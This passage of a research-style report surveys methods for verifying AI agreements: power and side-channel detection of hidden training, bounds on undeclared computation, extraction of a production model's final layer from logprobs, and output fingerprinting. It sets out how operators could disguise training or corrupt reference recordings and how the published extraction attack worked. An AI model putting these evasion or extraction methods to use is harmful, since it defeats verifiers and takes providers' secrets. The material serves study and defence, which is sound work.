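where *P* is the share of recordings with that label that really belong to the class, and *R* is the share of the class that the detector finds. A detector with *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5 would score only 0.67, so a high value requires few false alarms as well as few misses.

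These results are good evidence that the mark of training isn't specific to one model. They are weaker evidence about inference in a data centre, because the inference recordings only captured the GPU reading prompts, and generating text loads a GPU quite differently. Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimizer update, which a real five-second recording might miss if the updates were far apart.

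Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to mislead their detector by disguising training. This lowered some detection rates, to between 48% and 88% in the hardest case. Adding a rule that looks for the dip during the optimizer update raised them to at least 98%, but the rule caused some additional false alarms on recordings they had not used to calibrate it. Disguising the training also reduced its speed by between 28% and 69% on the four models for which they report the slowdown. At the upper end, an operator would need more than three times as many chips or as much time to do the same training. That would put off many companies, but a government determined to break a treaty might accept it.

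A verifier might not need such a fast probe. The detector was still 94.6% accurate when the researchers kept only one in 256 readings. An agreement could therefore help protect confidentiality by limiting how much detail the verifier records. The reduced rate, about 38,000 readings a second, would be far too slow for the attack in *Kraken*, which relied on an oscilloscope taking 20 billion. But Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of networks from only 47,000 readings a second. They used older GPUs and much smaller networks, so the comparison is rough. Still, a sampling limit that protects a model's weights may not protect its architecture.

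Gargiulo and Kulp published two detectors, which Kimpson later tried on his own recordings, also made on an H200 with the same kind of probe. One detector, trained on disguised as well as ordinary work, caught the hidden training in three test runs but also labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of cases but completely missed one of the hidden runs. Kimpson's model was much smaller than theirs and his recording equipment was different, which may explain some of the errors. But a verifier couldn't have predicted these errors from the detectors alone and would have had to test both on the equipment in use.

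### Checking only the declared work

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that a well-resourced government could probably fool a detector that classifies work from high-level measurements such as power draw. They suggested that inspectors first get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that a chip is running an approved workload, and record the chip's activity while it runs. The inspectors would then not need to read the code as long as later measurements match the recording. If the measurements change, or the operator changes its workloads substantially, the inspectors would look at the code again.

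A signature check tests whether side-channel recordings of a chip match the work its operator declared. The verifier doesn't need examples of forbidden work, and because it records the operator's own chips, it doesn't have to rely on a detector built elsewhere. The check is also harder to evade than an ordinary classifier, because hidden training has to resemble the declared work, not just look unlike training.

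Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tried this with external measurements, and ran one on a single H200. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. He trained his detector, an isolation forest, only on recordings of that work. It repeatedly splits the recordings at random points and gives higher scores to those that take fewer splits to separate from the rest, because unusual recordings usually take only a few. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of a separate set of declared-work recordings did not exceed.

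On a separate test day, Kimpson placed 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, within periods of declared inference. He did not score four that were cut short by the end of a recording. The monitor caught the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds from the first training step to the alarm. In 47 cases the alarm was already on when the episode began, and he counted these as detections after checking how often the monitor raised alarms in the gaps between episodes. An ordinary classifier trained on examples from the same chip also caught all 188.

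The two differed more in their false alarms. The signature check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. During those 28 minutes the chip was generating text, and the signature check raised no false alarms while the classifier raised three. Because the test was so short, the signature check's true rate during text generation could still be as high as six false alarms an hour. The test day also included no prompt reading.

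Its margin was also thin. Scores for declared work ranged from 0.39 to 0.68, and the threshold was 0.629. The lowest score for the hidden run that most resembled declared work was 0.658. A modest change in the chip's normal behaviour could push permitted work over the threshold, or lead a verifier to raise the threshold so far that the verifier missed some training.

The chip's behaviour changes from day to day. In a smaller experiment, Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of text generation in one session. It flagged 29% of the text generation he recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same session. His main reference, which covered several sessions, flagged only 0.6% of the text generation on the test day. He set the thresholds differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that inspectors would need several visits before relying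 on a reference.

An alarm from a signature check means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also reacted to a program that ran all the steps of training but discarded every update, so that no model improved. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not show that anyone broke the agreement. The operator may have made a mistake or had a legitimate reason to change its plans.

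### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check relies on two sets of recordings. One trains the detector to recognize declared work, and the other determines the alarm threshold. Kimpson tested the effect of leaving some declared work out of one or both sets.

In one experiment, both sets contained only text generation. The detector had no examples of an idle chip, so the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless in this state, but the verifier can see at once that something is wrong and record the missing work.

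In the other kind of failure, the monitor raises no alarms. Kimpson again taught the detector only text generation, but this time idling made up half of the recordings used to set the threshold. The detector hadn't learned to recognise idling, so it gave those recordings very high scores, higher than those for training. Because 95% of the recordings have to score below the threshold, it rose to the level of the idle scores, above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. To a verifier who saw only the alarms, it would have looked slightly better than the monitor that worked, which had raised one alarm on declared work.

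Inspectors could make either mistake in good faith. An operator could also corrupt the reference by secretly training a model while the inspectors were recording. Depending on which set those recordings ended up in, either the detector would learn to treat training as normal or the threshold would rise, and nothing would alert the inspectors in either case. Kimpson therefore argues that the verifier needs recordings made under conditions that prevent the operator from training. He points out that nuclear warhead inspectors have a similar problem. If they verify a warhead by comparing it with a template, they first have to establish that the template is genuine.

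A verifier can look for silent failures by running some training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it. Kimpson calls known test cases like this positive controls. His working monitor flagged every recording of ordinary, undisguised training, while the one that had failed silently flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have been enough to expose the failure.

The same test can miss other faults. When Kimpson added a small amount of training to the recordings that set the threshold, the monitor still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, which looks very different from declared work, but it no longer caught a hidden run that looked more like declared work. A useful test case has to resemble declared work as closely as the training it represents, and a verifier can't be sure how close a determined operator might get. A signature check needs no examples of training to get started,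 but the verifier needs a varied supply of them to find out whether it still works.

### From one chip to a data centre

Both studies of an external probe used a single H200 and models far smaller than the largest in use. Kimpson's monitor had to learn the tasks of only one model, but a real operator might serve many models under changing demand and would have to declare them all. He did not test how quickly the work of recording a reference grows as more workloads are declared. The telemetry study covered larger systems, with up to eight GPUs and training on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but it also used only one computer at a time.

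Gargiulo and Kulp, like Kimpson, did not test against an operator who adapts to the detector. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which the evaders and the detector adapted to each other, and in the last round the evaders could inspect the detector. They tested only evasion methods that work through PyTorch, a standard machine learning package, not programs that control the GPU at a lower level. A state trying to hide a large training run would have the staff to write such programs.

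Somebody also has to install the probes and guard them against tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this would require physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. Even a low rate of false alarms would become a burden in a large data centre. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. A verifier could investigate only when many chips raise alarms together, since a large training run needs many chips at once, but neither study tested such a rule.

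Another option is a single meter on a building's power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for the rhythm of chips calculating and exchanging results. An overheating GPU or a congested connection can slow the entire run for hours, which makes the rhythm drift, and a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The paper therefore tracks the drifting rhythm with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. With five-minute recordings and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide. Two readings a second were enough. When the evidence from a whole day of recordings was combined, there were false alarms on only 3 of 2,000 days of permitted work.

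All of those days were simulated. Data-centre companies keep detailed measurements of their power use private, and the researchers had to invent their model of inference. They based it on how inference services are known to schedule work but did not check it against real recordings. An operator might also install batteries that smooth the building's power use, perhaps just to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then have to place its meter between the batteries and the chips.

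A meter of this kind is also less useful under an agreement that permits fine-tuning or small training runs. These have a rhythm too, which the meter would detect, but it would not measure the size of the run. To determine the size, the verifier needs an estimate of how much computing the chips have done.

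## Side channels: how much computing a power reading can rule out

Many AI rules depend on the size of a training run. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes any later fine-tuning, so a developer could cross the threshold well after the original training run.

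*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an agreement could set its threshold in operations per second instead of total operations. Inspectors can estimate that rate by counting chips and looking up their specifications. To check a limit on total operations, they also need to know what the chips did.

One way to find out is to ask for records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total, using the formula

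operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves. A thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds at 40% utilisation and twice as many at 80%. An outsider can count chips and see when they are on, but gets the utilisation figure from the operator. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

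Every operation uses energy, so a chip's power use gives some indication of how much computing it has done. In 2025 Baker and colleagues suggested estimating the total by multiplying the chip's measured power by its efficiency, in operations per joule, and adding up the results over time. They warned that the efficiency would be hard to determine. Kimpson and colleagues have since worked out how much a verifier could conclude from the energy total if the operator were trying to mislead it.

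### The energy cost of an operation

Their model of a chip's power is

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *P* is the power in watts, *F* is the number of operations per second and *r* is the energy cost of one operation in joules. *P*₀ is the overhead, the power that goes to things other than computing, such as cooling and the current that leaks through an idle chip. The meter records only *P*.

The verifier could calculate *F* directly if *r* and *P*₀ were fixed, but *r* depends on the job. A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so the energy per operation depends on how much circuitry switches and at what voltage. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used to multiply matrices on an A100. The number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it arranges them) changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a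 factor of 1.9, and where the chip stored them in memory changed it by only 4%. The combination that used the most energy took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the one that used the least took 0.79, a 25-fold difference.

Other researchers had already noticed the effect of the values. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that changing only the input values, with the same program and input size, could change an A100's power by up to 67%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a later study that found changes approaching 40% and repeated some of its experiments on three other kinds of GPU, including the H100.

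Suppose a meter records 250 joules and the verifier knows that 50 of them were overhead. The remaining 200 joules could be 100 operations at 2 joules each or 200 operations at 1 joule each. The verifier can't tell from the reading alone which job ran, even though one is twice the size of the other.

### What the meter cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as a ratio, β. It is the largest amount of undeclared computing that a power reading cannot rule out, divided by the most computing the chip could have done in the same period using the declared number format.

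In the example, suppose the operator declares 100 operations on a chip that could have done 400. If each declared operation used between 1 and 2 joules, the declared work used between 100 and 200 joules, so as many as 100 joules may have gone to something else. The verifier knows nothing about that other work, which might use as little as half a joule per operation. The verifier therefore can't rule out 200 undeclared operations, and β is 200/400, or 0.5.

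Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The full bound is the smaller of an energy limit and a time limit:

energy limit = [*h*(*r*_high − *r*_low) + Δ*P*₀ / *F*_max] / *r*_hidden

time limit = (1 − *h*) × γ

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up, *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might use, and Δ*P*₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead. *F*_max is the chip's peak speed in the declared format, and *r*_hidden is the least energy that an undeclared operation might use. The last term, γ, allows for undeclared work in a faster format than the declared one.

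For an A100 with declared work in a 16-bit format, a declared operation costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules and an undeclared one at least 0.51. The overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts. The chip's peak speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit ones, so γ is 2. The bound is loosest when declared work takes up 42% of capacity:

energy limit = (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

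time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

β can exceed 1 because the chip runs faster in the 8-bit format. By the same formulas, β is only about 0.26 for a chip with no declared work, where the overhead is the only uncertainty, and 0.2 for one that is 90% busy, where little time is left. But the operator decides how busy the chip is, so the only figure a verifier can promise in advance is 1.16.

This worst case may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work can all use as little energy as possible at once. To find out how much of the uncertainty was real, the researchers ran pairs of jobs with the same declared work and added undeclared work to one job in each pair. The energy totals still passed the verifier's test when the undeclared work used 41% of the chip's capacity. A better analysis of the same total therefore can't bring β below 0.41.

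### What this means for a threshold

Together, 10,000 A100s can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations a second. If the result for one chip applies to all of them, then with β at 1.16 the undeclared work that the meters can't rule out would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 32 days. It would take three months with β at 0.41, and about 21 months at 0.059, the lowest value that Kimpson and colleagues obtained. The corresponding times for California's threshold of 10²⁶ are ten and a half months, two and a half years and 17 years.

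A verifier with only power readings and a confirmed number format therefore couldn't certify for long that such a site had stayed below either threshold. At 0.059, it could rule out a large secret training run for long enough to be useful. Watching for longer reduces the error from meter noise but doesn't reduce β, and the amount of computing that β represents keeps growing.

The meter helps even in the worst case. A verifier who knew only the chips' peak speed would have to assume they might be doing undeclared 8-bit work all the time, which would make β equal to 2.

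Useful training would take longer than these times. β counts every operation, and the 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. The undeclared operations in the paired jobs used almost as little energy. When the researchers ran a layer of a real language model in an 8-bit format, each operation used about five times as much, so the same spare energy would have allowed far fewer useful operations.

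### Two assumptions

The calculation assumes that the operator can't falsify the meter reading and that the declared work ran. If the operator in the example never ran its 100 declared operations, all 200 joules would be available for other work, enough for 400 operations at half a joule each. The verifier can't detect this from the power reading, so it needs another way to check the declaration, such as rerunning part of the declared work. Baker and colleagues also recommend checking whether an operator has declared the same job more than once.

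The experiments also assumed that the meter could be trusted, and they took their energy readings from the chip's own counter. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the power sensor on A100s and H100s samples only 25% of the running time. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't establish whether the energy counter has the same gap, and they allowed for an error of 5%. A separate meter on the power supply would include power conversion losses and possibly cooling, making the overhead more uncertain.

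The figure of 1.16 could also be too low. The researchers could not control the chip's clock speed on the computing cluster they used, and clock speed affects the chip's voltage and so the energy each operation uses. An operator who does control it could make the range of possible energy per operation wider than they measured. The researchers also tested only the A100, and they have no version of the formula for a whole data centre, where the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

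The calculation doesn't cover chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looks for signs of these chips in electricity grid data. He estimates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as about 20 American households, and that a site of this size with its own meter would be easy to notice. He suggests that combining grid data with readings from meters inside declared data centres could limit how much hidden hardware a declared site might contain, but leaves that for future work.

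### How a verifier could narrow the range

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far β would fall as the verifier learned or assumed more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Type | β |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier has the power reading and has confirmed the number format | Check | 1.16 |
| The verifier runs the declared work again, knowing the original clock speed and where the data sat in memory | Check | 0.34 |
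| Undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model layer in the tests | Assumption | 0.071 |
| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | Assumption | 0.059 |

Running the declared work again shows how much energy it should have used, which removes most of the uncertainty about *r*. But energy use changes with clock speed, and β stays at about 1 unless the verifier knows that speed. The verifier could get it from a signed report by the chip, from a rule that fixes it for the whole site, or perhaps from an antenna that picks up the chip's radio emissions. None of these methods is ready for use. The β of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's hardware closely matches the operator's. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but the researchers think β might be about 0.54 with chips from different manufacturers.

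The last two reductions depend on assumptions about what the operator is trying to do, which the verifier can't confirm with the meter. The first assumption is plausible if the concern is secret training, since multiplying zeros trains nothing. But the researchers measured only two configurations of one model's layer and do not claim that all useful work uses as much power. Another reasonable assumption is that secret training would use a 16-bit format, because the researchers consider 8-bit integers unsuitable for training a frontier model. That alone would lower β from 1.16 to 0.66.

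### Recognising training and measuring it

These results are compatible with the high detection rates of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and Kimpson's signature check, because the detectors and the bound use different parts of the signal. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier does not use the overall strength of the current, while β is calculated from total energy alone. A recording can therefore have a pattern that clearly indicates training and still leave the number of operations uncertain. The paired jobs had to match only in total energy, so they don't show that undeclared work would have escaped a pattern-based detector.

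The 97% accuracy of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector does not indicate how much computing an operator could hide. A β of 0.059, by contrast, means that even perfect meter readings could not rule out undeclared work amounting to 5.9% of capacity.

A detector can fail on work unlike its training examples. Kimpson notes that the telemetry classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* caught only 43% of one kind of disguised training. The bound doesn't require the verifier to anticipate disguises, but it fails if an operation can use less energy than the researchers assumed or if the declaration is false. Even if the verifier applies it correctly, the bound may be too loose to show whether anyone crossed the threshold.

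Baker and colleagues expect that a power measurement might yield a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was doing inference. Combining the measurement with a detector that reliably distinguishes training from inference could eliminate some of these options.

Baker and colleagues also describe a method that does not depend on how much energy an operation uses. The verifier uses the meters only to see when chips are active, and compares that time with the time the declared work should have taken. Suppose an operator declares 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ a second. At 50% utilisation, the work should take about 556,000 chip-hours. If the meters show 694,000, the operator may have used the other 138,000 for something else, or its software may have achieved only 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier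 could help operators make slow software more efficient, to avoid wrongly accusing them.

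## Model extraction: one finding published as an attack and as an audit

A power meter must be attached to the chips or at least to the building, but a customer who can only send prompts can also learn something about a model's size from the numbers that some services return with the text. Two teams independently published the mathematics behind this in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) presented it as an attack that recovers part of a secret model, and proposed defences. Finlayson and colleagues also described a leak of company secrets, but they thought companies might choose to leave the leak in place because customers could use it to check on the companies. Each team acknowledged the other's work.

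### Why the outputs fill so little space

A language model's logits are the product of the matrix *W* and the hidden vector *h*. If *h* has *d* entries, a number called the model's hidden dimension or width, then *W* has *d* columns, and the multiplication amounts to

ℓ = *Wh* = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*_d *w*_d

where *w*₁ to *w*_d are the columns of *W*. The prompt affects only the multipliers *h*₁ to *h*_d, while the columns stay the same. Every output is therefore a mixture of the same *d* columns, and all possible outputs lie in a subspace with at most *d* dimensions. This is the low-rank theorem. If a model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its outputs never enter the other 95,904 dimensions.

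Finlayson and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a toy model that has one hidden dimension and three tokens. Suppose its only column is (2, 1, −1). When *h* is 1 the logits are (2, 1, −1), and when *h* is 2 they are (4, 2, −2). All the outputs fall on one line through the origin in three-dimensional space, so this model can't produce (2, 2, 0). The outputs of a second model with the column (1, 3, 0) fall on a different line. The two lines meet only at the origin, so a single output is almost always enough to tell the models apart.

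The rank of a set of outputs is the number of independent directions in it. In the toy model, the rank stays at 1 however many outputs an observer collects. With a real model, it rises with more outputs until it reaches the model's width, *d*, provided the prompts are varied enough to use every dimension. It then stops rising, so the observer can read the width from the final rank.

Computers round their numbers, which blurs that point, so researchers calculate the singular values of the set and look for a sharp drop. These values measure how far the outputs spread in each direction. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose widths were already public, and for five of them the result was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small they measured 757 instead of 768. The model barely used the remaining 11 dimensions, which became visible only when the researchers ran it at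 higher numerical precision. The method measures the width a model uses, which can be slightly less than the width its designers gave it.

Services return logprobs instead of logits, but this makes almost no difference, because converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same amount from every logit. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, subtracting the average from either the logits or the logprobs gives 1, 0 and −1.

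Researchers had known about the low rank for years. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) treated it as a weakness in the models, since a model that is too narrow can't represent all the probability patterns in real language. In 2024, the two teams showed what an outsider could learn from it.

### What the teams recovered

The outputs reveal more than the width. Any *d* independent outputs span the same subspace as the columns of *W*, and from them Carlini and colleagues could recover *W* itself, apart from one unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix. Outputs alone can't remove that last uncertainty. For any invertible matrix *G*,

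*Wh* = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*)

so a model with *WG* as its final layer and suitably altered hidden vectors would give exactly the same answers.

OpenAI gave the team permission to test five of its models. The team recovered the final layers of two older ones, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12 in charges, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never published. OpenAI confirmed both widths. The team also measured the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed these figures too but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers chose not to extract that model's final layer, estimating that doing so would cost between $2,000 and $8,000 depending on the version.

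Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and because corrupted outputs can only raise the measured rank. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference.

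The argument from powers of two is fairly weak. Carlini and colleagues found that another OpenAI model, babbage-002, had a width of 1,536, and two of the four widths they list for Meta's LLaMA models, 5,120 and 6,656, aren't powers of two either. The measurement supports a ceiling of about 4,650, and 4,096 is an informed guess below it. That estimate was public, but nobody had confirmed it. The model's owner had confirmed the other team's figure, which wasn't made public.

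Both teams had to reconstruct complete outputs because the services returned logprobs for only a few tokens at a time. To do this, they used logit bias, an option that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google have since restricted this option in response to the attack.

### What an overseer gains

A model's width roughly indicates its size. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters (weights), so Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. Its total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

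The subspace also identifies the model. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one checkpoint of the open model Pythia 70M, a copy saved partway through training. The output fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not the subspaces of the checkpoints just before and after it, or of similar models. Because the test doesn't require the prompt, an auditor could use it to catch a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if the company has added hidden instructions to disguise the model.

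An auditor who repeats the measurement may also be able to tell what kind of update a company has made. Finlayson and colleagues suggest the following interpretations. LoRA, in the third row, is an efficient way to fine-tune a model by adding a small correction to some of its layers.

| Change between two checks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same outputs, same subspace | No update |
| Different outputs, same subspace | A new hidden prompt, or retraining that left the final layer alone |
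| Subspace differs in a few dimensions | A LoRA update to the final layer |
| Subspace differs throughout | Full fine-tuning |

They had no efficient way to detect the LoRA case and left it for later work. They also warned that a company could fine-tune a stolen model slightly to avoid a match. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, tested both problems on Google's open model Gemma. They kept a copy of Gemma's final layer and measured how far other models' outputs lay from its subspace. The average distance was 0.00008 for Gemma itself. LoRA updates to the inner layers left it close to zero, but updates to the final layer raised it to around 700,000, further than the separately trained Gemma-2. A simple test of whether the outputs fit would therefore have missed copies with an updated final layer.

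Yang and Wu then counted how many new dimensions each model's outputs added to Gemma's subspace. With 300 outputs, the copies with an altered final layer added between 11 and 22 dimensions, while Gemma-2 added all 300. The altered copies still shared nearly all of the original's subspace, so small changes to the final layer don't hide where a model came from. But Yang and Wu tested only LoRA updates to one model, and a company that retrained every layer might escape detection.

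### What stays hidden

With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the final layer holds about 410 million parameters, or roughly 6% of a 7-billion-parameter model. The mathematics relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, so it doesn't extend to the earlier layers, which include other kinds of steps. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a blog post with the same title as the paper, answers "Probably not" to the question of whether the attack could be extended to a whole model, but says other attacks might do better.

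An auditor also can't tell from the subspace what a developer trained the model on or whether the model is safe. In their experiment, Yang and Wu fine-tuned the inner layers on new data without moving the subspace. A company could in principle remove a model's safety training in the same way. An auditor would see that the outputs had changed, but would have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether it had become more dangerous.

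A company can also falsify the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768 by adding random noise in extra directions, too weak to affect the model's answers noticeably. They proposed this as a defence against thieves, but it would mislead an auditor too. But it only makes a model look wider, and a company trying to stay below a size limit would want its model to look narrower.

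The teams differed over what companies should do. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in someone extracting one layer. They were more concerned that someone might extend the attack, since researchers had previously thought it impractical to extract exact parameters from a commercial model. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor build a better model, and that customers gain a way to notice unannounced changes. They concluded that companies didn't need to change their services. Their argument is stronger if the attack can't go beyond the final layer, but in 2024 neither team could be sure that it couldn't.

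### Would a model's width help to enforce any rule?

For the main thresholds, the answer is no, because the EU and California both count training operations. The number of parameters is only one part of that calculation. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work, so roughly

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

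Training a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 8 × 10²² operations on 2 trillion tokens and 8 × 10²³ on 20 trillion, but the model's width would be the same in both cases.

A European regulator doesn't need to infer the width. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary of the EU AI Act by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists a model's architecture and number of parameters among the facts that most providers must document and give to the AI Office on request.

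But *Article 51* of the EU AI Act also allows the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters. An outside estimate could help someone without access to the company's documents decide whether a model deserves a closer look, and could help the regulator check those documents. If a company declares a width of 4,096 but the outputs have a rank of 8,192, either the declaration is wrong or the company is serving a different model. A measured rank of 4,600 would be much weaker evidence, as the gpt-3.5-turbo measurement showed.

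The width is therefore more useful for checking a declaration than for enforcing a limit. A regulator could also learn from a change in width that the model on sale is no longer the one it assessed, although this check would miss a replacement of the same width.

### Outputs on an ellipse

Anyone who has worked out a model's subspace can invent outputs that lie inside it. This makes outputs less reliable as evidence, because a user could fabricate a harmful response and blame it on a company. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposed a stricter test, based on a property that Carlini and colleagues had described in an appendix.

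Nearly all current language models normalise the hidden vector just before the final layer, which means they scale it to a fixed length. Vectors of the same length lie on the surface of a sphere, and the final layer stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse with as many dimensions as the model's width. Suppose a model has two hidden dimensions and its final layer stretches one of them by a factor of three. Within the plane that contains its outputs, every output satisfies

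*x*²/9 + *y*² = 1

The points (3, 0) and (0, 1) lie on this ellipse. The point (3, 1) is in the same plane, so it would pass the earlier test. But it gives 2 instead of 1, so it can't have come from the model.

The researchers tested the signature on four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss. They first moved each model's outputs into the subspaces of the others, so that only the ellipse could distinguish them. In every comparison, the model that had produced the outputs was the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from a checkpoint saved shortly before training ended.

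A checker needs the logprobs for a single token position and the parameters of the final layers. It doesn't need the prompt or the rest of the model. The logprobs have to cover the whole vocabulary, or at least as many tokens as the model's width. With fewer tokens, the checker can sometimes rule a model out but can't confirm a match.

To forge an output by any method the researchers know of, an outsider would first have to find the ellipse. Its equation has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, where *d* is the width, so the outsider would need 131,840 outputs for a width of 512 and about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. The researchers estimated that collecting enough outputs at OpenAI's September 2025 prices would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The forger would then have to fit the ellipse to the data. The time this takes grows with the sixth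 power of the width, so doubling the width makes it 64 times as long. The researchers extrapolated that it would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, but they timed the calculation only for widths up to 256 and warn against taking the larger figures too literally. They also couldn't rule out a shortcut that avoids fitting the ellipse.

They suggest that the law could require companies to give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the company denied producing it, the third party could check whether the output's logprobs lay on the ellipse. The ellipse works like a secret key that two people share to authenticate messages, so anyone who holds it can also forge an output. The court would therefore have to trust the third party. It would also have to consider whether the user had pieced together genuine outputs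 from different conversations, since the signature covers each token position separately.

The proposal also depends on the user having logprobs to submit, which someone using an ordinary chat product wouldn't have. In 2025 the researchers knew of only one major commercial provider, OpenAI, that still offered them, and only for a few models. A company could also avoid identification by slightly altering its outputs, which would erase the signature. The lack of a match therefore doesn't clear the company, though a match with the ellipse can support a claim that its model produced the output.

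### Separating the audit from the attack

Companies restricted logprobs presumably because thieves could use them. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) looked for a signature that needs only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. Seven tokens have 5,040 possible orders, but a random final layer of width three could produce only 352 of them. In a real model the proportion is so small that an order that fits one model almost never fits another. After one more training step on Pythia 70M, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of the 100 complete rankings they tested.

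Constructing a final layer that allows a given set of rankings is provably NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The proof covers the hardest cases, and typical ones might be easier. It also leaves open whether someone could fake an individual output without reconstructing the layer.

An attacker can also reconstruct the final layer from complete rankings, though only approximately, and this takes a much longer list than an auditor needs to identify the model. For one version of Pythia 70M, the top 370 or so tokens were enough to rule out a closely related model about half the time. The reconstructed final layer was a worse approximation than the related model's own layer until the lists reached about 16,000 tokens. A company could therefore publish lists that are long enough to identify its model but too short to expose its parameters.

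Companies would have to decide to do this, because the lists are far longer than those they usually return. In the researchers' one test on a larger model, Olmo 3 8B, distinguishing the original from the version fine-tuned to follow instructions took the top 2,481 tokens. In the survey by Chauvin and colleagues, the OpenRouter endpoints that returned logprobs gave them for at most 20 tokens.

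## Fingerprinting: checking which model is being served

An outside auditor usually gets only the text of an answer and perhaps a few logprobs, rather than a long ranking of tokens, but it can request as many answers as it can afford. A fingerprint is a measurable pattern in those answers that identifies a model or shows that it has changed. For example, when Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked several models for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

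### Three claims

Auditors use fingerprints to support three different claims, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | What the auditor compares the endpoint with |
|---|---|
| This is model X | Fingerprints of many known models |
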